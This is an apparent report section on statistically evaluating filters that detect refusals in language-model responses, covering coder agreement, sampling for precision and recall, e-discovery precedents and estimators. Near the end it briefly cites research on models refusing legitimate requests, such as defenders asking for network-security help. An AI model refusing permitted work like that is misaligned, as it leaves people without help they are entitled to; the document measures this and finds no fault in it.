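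Even a long codebook can contradict itself. The general description of the categories puts questions about future events under "unknown information", but the examples for "knowledge cutoff" include a question about the weather in 2050. Two careful coders could label such a question differently and each find support in the codebook.

### Labelling with a machine's suggestions

Von Recum and colleagues started with a small set of known refusals and used software to search public fine-tuning datasets for similar responses. A language model then checked the best candidates. Because this process had already selected for refusals, the coders mainly had to decide why a model had refused rather than whether it had.

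For the larger of the researchers' two datasets, GPT-4o suggested categories for each of 8,650 responses, and one of eight people checked each suggestion and changed it where necessary. For the smaller dataset, four people labelled 501 of the same responses without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions or one another's choices. The researchers picked these 501 to be as varied as possible, so they include more odd and ambiguous cases than a random sample would.

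Pre-labelling saves much time, but a person checking a suggestion may accept a category they would never have chosen alone. These coders seemed to tend to leave defaults unchanged. The form preset their confidence rating to 100, and they changed it so rarely that the researchers discarded the scores. In the larger dataset, 72.4% of responses received a single category, which the researchers acknowledge may partly reflect GPT-4o usually suggesting only one. The project also tracked how many responses each coder finished, not how many labels they assigned, so coders had little reason to add a second label.

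GPT-4o's suggestions were too unreliable to accept without checking. On the 501 varied responses, they matched the majority choice of the four independent coders only 51.1% of the time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two coders working alone would choose the same category for 60% of responses, and that each would choose the machine's category for 50%. Now both see the machine's suggestion, and each independently accepts it without thinking 80% of the time. Both accept it in 64% of cases, only one does in 32%, and neither does in 4%. Their agreement therefore rises from 60% to 82% (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.6), although neither has read any more carefully. Each coder's agreement with the machine rises even more, from 50% to 90%, so a filter based on the same model would look excellent when tested against these labels.

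The simplest safeguard is to have people label a random part of the data without suggestions and compare their labels with the assisted ones. The 501 responses have both kinds of label, so comparing them would give some idea of how much the suggestions influenced the labellers.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Researchers use three main statistics to describe how far coders agree.

- Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both coders: Po = items with matching labels / all items.
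- Cohen's kappa compares this with Pe, the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each kept using every label as often as they did: κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).
- Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead: α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the disagreement observed and De is the disagreement expected by chance.

Kappa and alpha both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Basic kappa compares two coders, while alpha can handle any number of coders and items that some of them skipped, as often happens in large projects.

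Percent agreement is misleading when a label is rare. If two coders each mark 20 of the same 1,000 responses as refusals, but both mark only 10 of the same ones, their percent agreement is still 98%. Yet they agree on only 10 of the 30 responses that at least one of them marked as a refusal.

| | Coder B: refusal | Coder B: no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: refusal** | 10 | 10 |
| **Coder A: no refusal** | 10 | 970 |

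The two coders agree on 980 of 1,000 responses, or 98%. But if each had marked 20 responses at random, they would both mark a given response with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9608, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

Alpha comes to almost the same figure. The coders disagree on 2% of responses. Of their 2,000 labels, 40 were "refusal", so two labels drawn at random would differ 3.92% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.02 / 0.0392, or about 0.49.

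The coders agreed on 98% of responses, but kappa is low because each coder marked only half of the refusals the other marked. When two coders mark the same share p of responses, and each repeats a share s of the other's marks, kappa simplifies to (s − p) / (1 − p). For a rare label, p is close to zero, so kappa is close to s, which is 0.5 here. If refusals had been common, and each coder had marked 500 responses with 490 in common, percent agreement would still be 98%, but kappa would be 0.96.

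Rare labels also make kappa unstable. If the two coders had agreed on 13 refusals instead of 10, kappa would have been 0.64, so a difference of three responses out of 1,000 would have made the codebook look considerably better.

### Lopsided labels in practice

Published studies have the same problem. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots to respond to users who described manipulative, narcissistic or callous behaviour and wanted approval for it. GPT-4o sorted the replies into four categories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the sorting as a check. One category, "ambivalent", was for replies that sent mixed signals.

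| Category | GPT-4o's count | Claude's count | Replies that both put here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcing | 29 | 32 | 26 |
| Corrective | 694 | 614 | 614 |
| Ambivalent | 39 | 116 | 35 |

GPT-4o and Claude agreed on 88.7% of the replies, but kappa was only 0.574. Since both labelled most replies corrective, they would have agreed on about 73% by chance. Labelling every reply corrective would have matched GPT-4o on 90.5% of them, more than Claude did, but kappa would have been zero.

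Claude labelled nearly three times as many replies "ambivalent" as GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o had labelled most of the extra ones "corrective". Henestrosa and colleagues explain that when a reply gave mixed signals, GPT-4o usually labelled it by the stronger one. The two models applied different thresholds for "ambivalent", and rewriting the definition could reduce the difference.

Henestrosa and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the majority vote of three people on 55 replies, chosen to represent the different categories. Agreement was lower than between the two models, at 82.7%, but kappa was higher, at 0.768. This implies that chance agreement was only about 25%, so the four categories must have been much more evenly represented. The researchers describe the agreement between the two models as comparable to the agreement with people. That is fair for the percentages, but the kappas come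 from such different mixtures of replies that they are of little use for judging which pair agreed better.

The imbalance was milder in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026). Two reviewers judged whether each of 100 invented test scenarios was good enough to use, and passed 83% and 84% of them. They agreed on 93%, against about 72% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.746. The researchers used the reviewers' comments to write a stricter automatic check on new scenarios, and in a later sample of 200 both reviewers passed 98%. Two people passing scenarios at random at that rate would agree on about 96% of them, so percent agreement would no longer reveal much about the reviewers.

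### What agreement can and cannot establish

Von Recum and colleagues report moderate agreement among the four people who labelled the 501 refusals. Alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 between pairs of coders, and from 0.497 to 0.608 between each coder and the majority of the others. No coder reached 0.67, which the researchers treat as sufficient. All four chose the same single category for 27% of the responses. Together, they assigned four or more different categories to 10.2% of the responses.

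People seem to agree much better on whether a model has refused than on why. Pattison and colleagues had two reviewers sort 200 responses into those that helped, those that deflected with sympathy or general advice, and flat refusals, and the reviewers reached a kappa of 0.883. Their task was somewhat easier, since they had three options instead of more than a dozen, and the researchers had worded the requests so that a model could hardly avoid either helping or declining. Von Recum and colleagues had instead sought out unusual cases. Still, a filter that only needs to detect refusals can probably be judged against more consistent human labels than one that sorts them by reason.

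High agreement between coders does not make their codebook correct. If a codebook tells two coders to mark every apology as a refusal, they may reach a kappa of 0.95 while wrongly marking condolence letters as refusals. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, two people trained on the same codebook are very similar methods, so their agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity. Evidence of validity could come from asking users whether they got what they wanted, or from asking people who have never seen the codebook to describe what each response does.

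Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because careless coding is only one of its causes. Many models in the von Recum data refused in one short sentence without giving a reason, so the coders had to guess it from the request. To tell "knowledge cutoff" from "training data limits", a coder would need to know what was in a model's training data, which is mostly secret. The "information hazards" category was so broad that coders often added it to refusals of racist or sexist requests because the model had mentioned psychological harm. More training for the coders would do little about the first two problems. The researchers suggest that some users might merge the categories for missing information.

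Checking which labels coders confuse helps decide how to respond to a low kappa. Better training or a third coder may help if the disagreements are scattered, but the codebook probably needs to change if they cluster on one pair of categories.

### Settling disagreements or keeping them

Many projects adjudicate disagreements. The coders discuss each disputed text, or a third person decides, until every text has one label. This catches simple slips and exposes gaps in the codebook. It also suits filters, which must either keep or remove each text. Evaluators need a single label for each text to count a filter's true and false positives.

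A counterargument is that some disagreements between coders are real differences of opinion. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, studied 35,108 tweets that 23 trained people had labelled for moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty. Agreement was low to moderate. The researchers compared an ordinary classifier, which gives one answer per tweet, with classifiers that also learned each person's labelling habits. The ordinary classifier predicted the individual labels with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 62.6. A version that learned only how readily each person used each label scored 66.8, and one that learned more detailed habits scored 72.8.

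Ren and colleagues conclude that the disagreements reflect personal perspectives, and that merging the labels hides them. The results show that much of the disagreement is systematic, because random slips can't be predicted. Some improvement was to be expected, though, because a classifier that gives one answer per tweet must mispredict at least one label whenever two people disagree. A person who has misread the codebook is also predictable, so whether a consistent habit is a legitimate view or a mistake has to be judged from the definition rather than the F1 scores.

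When human coders label data for testing a filter, whether they should settle disagreements on a single label probably depends on the question. Adjudication should usually work for deciding whether the user received the recipe they asked for, which is close to a matter of fact. Whether "you owe him better" presses a moral judgment on the reader is more a matter of opinion, and a forced consensus may only reflect the view of the most persistent coder.

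Saving every coder's label before any discussion lets researchers decide later how strictly to define a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues count a response as a refusal if at least a chosen share of coders call it one, and that share can be set high or low depending on the purpose. In the invented example below, four coders have each read 1,000 responses, and a filter has flagged some of those that at least one coder called a refusal.

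| Coders who call it a refusal | Responses | Of these, flagged by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 30 | 28 |
| Three | 10 | 7 |
| Two | 15 | 6 |
| One | 25 | 4 |

With the same filter and coders, if only unanimous cases count, 3% of the responses are refusals and the filter's recall is 93%. Requiring at least two votes gives a prevalence of 5.5% and a recall of 75%, and requiring only one gives 8% and 56%. An adjudicated dataset would contain only one of these results, and readers couldn't tell how much it depended on the 40 responses that only one or two coders considered refusals.

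## Estimating precision and recall from hand-coded samples

A badly drawn sample of responses gives wrong estimates of precision and recall, even if the coders label every response in it correctly.

### One filter and two samples

A random sample of the removed set is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall also requires a sample of the kept set, which contains the missed refusals.

Suppose a filter removes 50,000 of the 1,000,000 responses in a dataset. Coders then read random samples of 400 removed responses and 1,000 kept ones.

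| | Removed set | Kept set |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Responses coded | 400 | 1,000 |
| Refusals among them | 240 | 10 |
| Share | 60% | 1% |
| Estimated refusals in the whole set | 30,000 | 9,500 |

Precision is 240 / 400, or 60%. The dataset contains about 39,500 refusals (30,000 flagged and 9,500 missed), a prevalence of just under 4%. Recall is 30,000 / 39,500, or about 76%.

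Estimating recall requires scaling up the sample counts, because the coders read one in 125 of the removed responses but only one in 950 of the kept ones. Each refusal the filter missed in the sample therefore represents far more responses than each one it caught. Without scaling, recall would come out too high, at 96%, because the filter had flagged 240 of the 250 refusals the coders read.

Another mistake is to sample only the kept set and assume that everything in the removed set is a refusal. Recall would then seem to be 50,000 / 59,500, or 84%. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, warns that recall can be overestimated by sampling only the discarded documents, which correspond to the kept set here.

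### How much ten refusals can establish

The 76% estimate depends heavily on ten refusals, and another random sample of 1,000 responses could easily have contained six or fifteen. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. For 10 refusals in 1,000 responses, the exact interval is 0.48% to 1.83%, or about 4,600 to 17,400 missed refusals in the kept set. With precision held at 60%, recall could be as low as 63% (30,000 / 47,400) or as high as 87% (30,000 / 34,600).

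Precision is uncertain too, by about 5 percentage points either way, but this matters much less. Even if both errors combined in the worst way, recall would range from 61% to 88%.

Reading more of the kept set narrows the range for recall slowly. If the coders read 6,000 kept responses and found 60 refusals, recall would lie between about 71% and 81%. If they read 1,000 and found no refusals, the kept set could still contain up to about 3,500, and recall could be as low as 90%.

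A single random sample of 1,400 responses from the whole dataset would have given about the same range for recall. But only about 70 of them would have come from the removed set, so precision would have been uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

A single sample estimates recall much less precisely when the target is rarer. In an example from JD Supra's *There is no one size fits all sample*, a control sample gives a recall of 75% with an interval from 35% to 97%, which matches finding 6 of only 8 relevant documents. The article estimates that narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take a sample of between 9,500 and 38,000 documents. Sampling the discarded documents separately can give a narrower interval. In an example from ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, an estimated 60 to 810 relevant documents remain in the discard pile, which puts recall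 between 83% and 99%.

These intervals account for random sampling error but not for coding errors, which distort the estimates most in the kept set because refusals there are so rare. If 5 of the 10 refusals were coders' mistakes, an error in 0.5% of the responses they read, the estimate of missed refusals would fall to 4,750 and recall would rise to 86%. Having a second person reread those ten responses takes little time, but it can't reveal refusals that the first coder overlooked.

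### Why balanced test sets mislead

Precision measured on a balanced set, with equal numbers of refusals and other responses, does not apply to a dataset where refusals are rare. Many people test filters on balanced sets, which spare coders from searching through thousands of ordinary responses to find a few refusals.

Medical statisticians describe a test by its sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity. For a filter, specificity is the share of texts without the behaviour that it correctly leaves unflagged. Applied to a million responses, a filter with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 90% of the responses that contain the behaviour and 10% of those that don't.

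| Prevalence | Refusals flagged | Other responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99,900 | 1% |

The filter has the same error rates in every row. At 1% prevalence, however, there are 99 other responses for every refusal. The filter flags 90% of refusals and 10% of other responses, so it wrongly flags 11 responses for every refusal it catches.

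The million-response filter wrongly flags responses less often. It flags 20,000 of the about 960,500 responses it should not flag, a specificity of about 97.9%. Its precision would be about 97% on a balanced test set, but it is 60% in the dataset.

Someone who knows the real prevalence of refusals can use results from a balanced test set to estimate precision on the full dataset, but the estimate may be very uncertain. Suppose the test set has 500 refusals and 500 non-refusals, and the filter wrongly flags 10 of the non-refusals. The true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%. If 4% of the dataset's responses are refusals and recall is held at 76%, precision could be anywhere from 46% to 76%. The range is wide because the test set has too few non-refusals to measure the false positive rate accurately, and that rate matters most when refusals are rare.

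The conversion also assumes that the test responses resemble those in the dataset. If the ordinary responses in the test are all plain answers to simple questions, the filter will wrongly flag a smaller share of them than it would in a dataset full of apologetic letters. Choosing test texts with another filter causes a related problem. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, tested on web pages that the blocklist had already flagged.

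### What lawyers' searches missed

For decades, lawyers have had to measure how many relevant documents their searches miss. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may search millions of emails by keyword to find them. The matching emails are like the data a filter removes, and the rest are like the data it keeps.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested keyword searches during the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The database held almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

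The researchers measured precision and recall for 40 of the requests. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The lawyers had seen only the documents the searches found, most of which were relevant, so they had no sign that the searches were missing, on average, four out of five relevant documents.

The missed documents often used words that nobody had thought to search for. The lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, but people who might have been to blame tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". For another request, the paralegals searched for three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

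For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of the unretrieved documents would have had to be very large. Blair and Maron instead sampled from parts of the database that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. They did not count relevant documents elsewhere, so the reported recall figures are maximums and true recall was probably lower. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why few people have repeated it.

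The searches also came from two lawyers and two paralegals working on one case with 1980s software. The 20% may not be typical of keyword searches, and is even less likely to be typical of refusal filters, whose targets vary less in wording. With either method, though, people can't judge recall by looking at what a search has found.

### Sampling the kept set in court

Some US courts now require the sampling that Blair and Maron found so difficult. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required a company that had searched by keyword to also check a random sample of the "null set", the documents that matched no keyword. The company had objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents in the null set "elusion", which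 is 1% in the million-response example.

A filter can have a low elusion rate and still miss many refusals. The one described above leaves only one refusal in every hundred responses it keeps, but it misses about a quarter of all refusals because it keeps so many responses.

The plaintiffs wanted a sample with a margin of error of 2%, which takes about 2,400 documents in the worst case, when the share being estimated is near 50%. With elusion near 1%, the same sample would give a margin of about 0.4 percentage points. In a kept set of 950,000 responses, that is still about 3,800 responses either way, so a small margin of error for elusion can leave a large one for recall.

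Another order from the same court, Gilbert (2018) in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, sets out a fuller design for reviews in which software helps to sort the documents. The sample mixes 500 documents already marked relevant, 500 that a person has marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded without anyone reading them. A lawyer who knows the case then codes all 3,000, with nothing to show where each document came from or how anyone had coded it before.

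Mixing the responses that the filter kept with those it removed prevents the coder from leaning towards the filter's decision. A coder who knows that the filter kept a response may read a vague reply as an ordinary answer, which would make recall look higher. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) states that recall estimates are valid only when the coding is independent, and that legal teams seldom meet this condition.

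Gilbert treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but also asks whether the missed documents contain anything new or important. The same question applies to filters. Adding one sentence to the list will catch the 9,500 missed refusals if they are near-copies of that sentence, but no short addition will catch them if they are varied.

The order counts only documents that remain after any keyword search, on the assumption that nothing important was lost before then. A recall estimate of 80% could therefore describe only the second stage, after the first had already lost half of the relevant documents.

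The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) closes this gap with a separate check on keyword searches. Reviewers code 400 of the documents the search selected and 6,000 of those it excluded. The search passes the numerical test if the excluded set contains at most 10% as many relevant documents as the selected set, meaning a recall of at least 91%. The million-response filter would fail, since its kept set contains 32% as many refusals as its removed set. For the later review of the selected documents, the protocol accepts a recall of 75%. The filter would narrowly pass that threshold, but the interval for its recall runs from 63% to 87%, so its true recall could be below 75%.

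### Two samples from Bluesky

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for harmful content on the social network Bluesky. Bluesky's moderation service attaches public labels such as "porn", "rude" and "threat" to posts. The study drew 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and another 1,000 at random from all 2025 posts. Members of the research team then judged whether each post was harmful under Bluesky's policies.

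The coders agreed with the service on 83.7% of the posts it had labelled harmful, a precision of 0.837. In the random sample, they found 27 harmful posts, 6 of which the service had labelled, a recall of 0.222. Like the lawyers' searches, the service had high precision but low recall.

The recall estimate comes from 27 harmful posts in the random sample, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 9% to 42%. Even at the upper end, the service would miss most harmful posts. It caught 6 of the 10 posts with the kinds of harm it labels automatically, mostly sexual or graphic images, but none of the 17 that would have needed a human moderator.

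The precision of 0.837 is an average across nine labels that counts each label equally, however often the service applied it. To cover rare labels, the researchers sampled about 111 posts for each, although "porn" accounts for about 7.4 million of the posts they collected and "threat" for fewer than 12,000. Precision was 100% for "porn" and 50.9% for "rude". Weighting each label by its number of posts raises overall precision to about 0.95, which estimates the share of all the service's labels that were correct.

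The researchers also judged replies without seeing the posts they answered. Nearly all the posts labelled "rude" were replies, so some of the apparent mistakes may be cases where Bluesky's moderators had context that the researchers lacked.

The random sample was an inefficient way to measure recall, because only 6 of its 1,000 posts carried a label. Bluesky publishes its labels, so in principle an auditor could count all the labelled posts and use the sample only to estimate the missed ones. If exactly 0.6% of all posts had correct labels, the same data would give a recall between about 16% and 32%.

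### Spending the coding where it counts

Sampling different groups at different rates is called stratified sampling. The groups (strata) can be defined by label, data source, response length or range of classifier scores. This saves work when coders can guess where the missed refusals are. With a classifier, missed refusals are likely to score just below the threshold.

Suppose the million-response filter is a classifier, and 50,000 of the kept responses have scores just under its threshold. Coders read 250 of these and find 35 refusals. They read 750 of the other 900,000 kept responses and find 2.

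| | Just below the threshold | Further below |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 50,000 | 900,000 |
| Responses coded | 250 | 750 |
| Refusals among them | 35 | 2 |
| Estimated refusals | 7,000 | 2,400 |

The estimate of 9,400 missed refusals is almost the same as before, and the coders still read 1,000 responses. But the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary between samples, falls from about 3,000 refusals to about 2,000. The coders would have to read more than twice as many responses in a simple random sample to get a standard error this small.

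The strata must be weighted by size. Treating the sample as a simple random sample, with 37 refusals in 1,000, would give an estimate of 35,150 missed refusals and understate recall at 46%. Leaving out the lower stratum would overstate recall at 81%, because the estimate would omit the 2,400 refusals there.

The Bluesky study shows why coders can't read only the posts that score just below a filter's thresholds. Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled image posts and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They ran these matches through a public version of Bluesky's automatic rules, which turn an image classifier's scores into labels. Two annotators read the 289 posts that the rules didn't flag and judged 36 to be harmful. Of these, 22 had a relevant score that fell below the threshold. The other 14 scored highly only in categories that the rules ignored, so a search just below the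 thresholds would not have found them.

A word list produces no score, but an auditor can still form strata. For example, if the list doesn't contain "sorry" or "instead", responses with those words may be worth sampling more heavily.

### Correcting a count for known errors

Some people only want to know how common refusals are. If they know a filter's error rates, they can correct its count without coding every new dataset. The usual method is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A filter's flags are a mixture of refusals it caught and other responses it flagged wrongly:

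flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose someone runs the million-response filter, with its sensitivity of 75.9% and specificity of 97.9%, on a new dataset and it flags 3% of the responses. The corrected prevalence of refusals is (0.03 + 0.979 − 1) / (0.759 + 0.979 − 1), or about 1.2%. The flagged share is 40% lower than the 5% in the old dataset, but the corrected prevalence is about 70% lower. The drop in flags is smaller because most of the flags in the new dataset are false positives.

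The correction is very sensitive to specificity when refusals are rare. If specificity were 97.5% instead of 97.9%, the estimate would be 0.7%, little more than half as much. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

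The formula can give a negative estimate. If the filter is expected to flag 2.1% of ordinary responses by mistake but flags only 2% of a dataset, the estimate would be about −0.1%. This can happen by chance or because the error rates don't apply to the new data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, and set negative estimates to zero. An estimate set to zero means that the flags can't be distinguished from false positives, so there may still be some true cases.

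At the other extreme, a filter may flag refusals and other responses at the same rate. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1, so the denominator is zero and the flagged share gives no information about prevalence. Filters close to this extreme give very unstable estimates.

The most doubtful assumption is that error rates measured on one dataset hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies its error rates to comparisons between two human reviewers, although its test data included no such pairs, and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, phrase matching overcounted refusals by GPT-5 mini and undercounted those by Opus 5, so its error rates clearly did not hold across models.

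In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. One judge scored 0.09 on biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on those from Qwen 2.5 7B, where the score is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a useless judge gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval did not reveal the mistake. An auditor comparing refusal rates across models should therefore hand-code some responses from each model.

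### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the filter's count on the full dataset, then measure how far the filter is off on a random sample that people have coded:

prevalence = flagged share in the full dataset − (flagged share in the sample − coded share in the sample)

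They call the part in brackets the rectifier. Suppose coders read 1,000 random responses from the million and mark 41 as refusals (4.1%), while the filter flags 52 of the same responses (5.2%). The filter has overcounted by 1.1 percentage points, and subtracting that from its 5% estimate for the full dataset gives 3.9%.

The coders' 4.1% would also be a valid estimate. Using the filter reduces the margin of error only if the filter's errors vary less from response to response than the refusals do. Here the margin falls from about 1.2 percentage points to 1.1. At 1% prevalence, the filter with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would make the interval about three times as wide as one from the coded sample alone, because it would disagree with the coders on a tenth of all responses.

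*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the filter:

prevalence = coded share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the full dataset − flagged share in the sample)

When λ is 0, the estimate doesn't use the filter, and when λ is 1, the formula is the same as the original. The method sets λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible, so a poor filter gets little weight.

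Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when both use the same randomly chosen coded subset. But Rogan-Gladen can reuse old error rates on a new dataset if they also apply there, while prediction-powered inference needs new coding for each dataset.

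The hand-coded texts must be a fair sample of the full dataset. If coders read only flagged responses, the rectifier can't correct for refusals that the filter missed. Analysts can sample some texts at higher rates than others if they know the rates and weight the results accordingly. But *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that every kind of text needs a real chance of selection. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that existing versions of the method have no general way to handle coded texts from a different source, and proposes ways to do so.

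The basic method also assumes that nobody built or tuned the filter on the coded sample. A word list expanded to catch every refusal in those 1,000 responses would make almost no errors on them. The rectifier would then be too small to correct the filter's errors on the rest of the data.

Rare behaviours are harder to measure because the usual confidence intervals rely on an approximation that works poorly when the sample contains only a few cases. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model's predictions to choose which items people label, reports that on one dataset of rare events its intervals missed the true value far more often than they should. When the sample contains only a few refusals, an exact interval calculated from the hand-coded responses is probably safer than a narrower one that relies on the filter.

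### Choosing a threshold

Measurements like these can also help decide where to set a classifier's threshold, once someone has put a rough cost on each kind of error. If a classifier's scores were true probabilities, the rule would be simple: remove a response when its probability of being a refusal exceeds

cost of a wrong removal / (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a missed refusal)

If missing a refusal is four times as bad as losing a good response, the filter should remove responses whose probability of being a refusal is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. But classifier scores often aren't true probabilities, so the share of refusals among responses that score 0.2 could be 5% or 60%. Hand-coding responses from each band of scores shows what share of them are refusals.

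In the million-response example, lowering the threshold would remove the 50,000 responses just below it, about 7,000 of which are refusals. Raising it would put back the 20,000 lowest-scoring responses in the removed set. Suppose coders have also found that 6,000 of those 20,000 are refusals.

| Threshold | Responses removed | Refusals removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30,000 | 24,000 | 80% | 61% |
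| Current | 50,000 | 30,000 | 60% | 76% |
| Lower | 100,000 | 37,000 | 37% | 94% |

The lower threshold would remove 7,000 more refusals but also 43,000 more good responses, so it is worthwhile only if missing a refusal is more than about 6 times as bad as losing a good response (43,000 / 7,000). The higher threshold would keep 14,000 more good responses but also 6,000 more refusals, so it makes sense if missing a refusal is less than about 2.3 times as bad (14,000 / 6,000). Between those ratios, the current threshold is the best of the three.

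Overall precision is misleading here, so the comparison uses the share of refusals in each band. Precision at the lower threshold is 37%, but that figure includes all the easy cases that the filter already removes. Only 14% of the extra responses that the lower threshold flags are refusals.

Many developers instead choose the threshold with the highest F1 score. In this example that is the higher threshold, with 0.69 against 0.67 and 0.53. F1 doesn't account for how bad a developer considers each type of error, so it would be a poor guide for someone who thinks a missed refusal is ten times as bad as a lost response.

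People rarely know exactly how much harm each kind of error does, but a rough ratio between the two is often enough to rule out some thresholds. The harm also depends on which responses the filter removes, since losing 43,000 scattered answers from a million may matter less than losing every answer on one subject.

The share of refusals in each band is also an estimate. In the band just below the threshold, 35 of the 250 coded responses were refusals, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 19%, which puts the break-even ratio for lowering the threshold between about 4 and 9. A threshold may also look best on one sample partly by chance, so its precision and recall should be measured on new responses that weren't used to choose it.

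## How well filters find refusals

Phrase lists find between 36% and 98.5% of the refusals that human coders find in the same responses. Results vary less for trained classifiers and language models used as judges, which most often err by labeling an answer a refusal because it contains a warning or a hedge. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who were studying something else and checked their refusal counts in an appendix, so the samples are small, from 50 to about 500 responses.

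### Phrase lists against human coders

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 language models to design toxic proteins and tested three ways of detecting refusals. Two people independently labelled 200 responses spread across the models. They agreed on 90.5% of them (kappa 0.81) and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 94 refusals and 106 answers.

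The first method was a list of 31 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", from a safety test called HarmBench. The second was GPT-4o. The third, from another safety test called SORRY-Bench, was a smaller model trained on human refusal labels. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Refusals found (of 94) | Answers wrongly flagged (of 106) | Precision | Recall |
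|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench phrase list | 53 | 4 | 93% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 98% | 89% |
| SORRY-Bench classifier | 87 | 13 | 87% | 93% |

The phrase list missed 41 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Since 53 of its 57 flags were correct, anyone who read only the flagged responses would have thought the list worked well. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study misjudged their searches in the same way.

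*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports an even lower recall, measured on hand-labelled responses to 50 harmful instructions. Its phrase list flagged none of the answers but found only 36% of the refusals. The list's overall accuracy was 68%, halfway between its accuracy on answers (100%) and on refusals (36%), so the sample must have held 25 of each, and the list found 9 of the refusals. With so few refusals, the true recall could be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

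The same researchers tried Llama Guard, a classifier Meta built to judge whether text is safe. It found 21 of the 25 refusals and wrongly flagged 3 answers. Safe responses are usually refusals when the request is harmful, but not when someone asks for a soup recipe, so this result probably doesn't apply to ordinary data.

The keyword detector in *Dialect vs Demographics* did much better, with 98.5% recall and perfect precision. The task probably helped, since a model that has to complete a single sentence has little room to refuse by politely changing the subject. The sampling also raised the measured recall. Reviewers read equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses and found only two or three refusals among the unflagged ones, or about 1%. If the detector flagged 5% of a dataset and missed refusals in 1% of the rest, its recall would fall to 84%.

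### Recovering precision and recall from agreement

Many papers report how often a filter agreed with people, but not the filter's precision and recall. Readers can calculate both if the paper also gives the share of responses that the filter called refusals and the share that people called refusals.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models refuse to help people defend computer networks. They collected 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. They searched for refusals with regular expressions, which are patterns that can match several wordings at once. One matches "i'm sorry, but i" followed by "can't", "cannot" or "won't".

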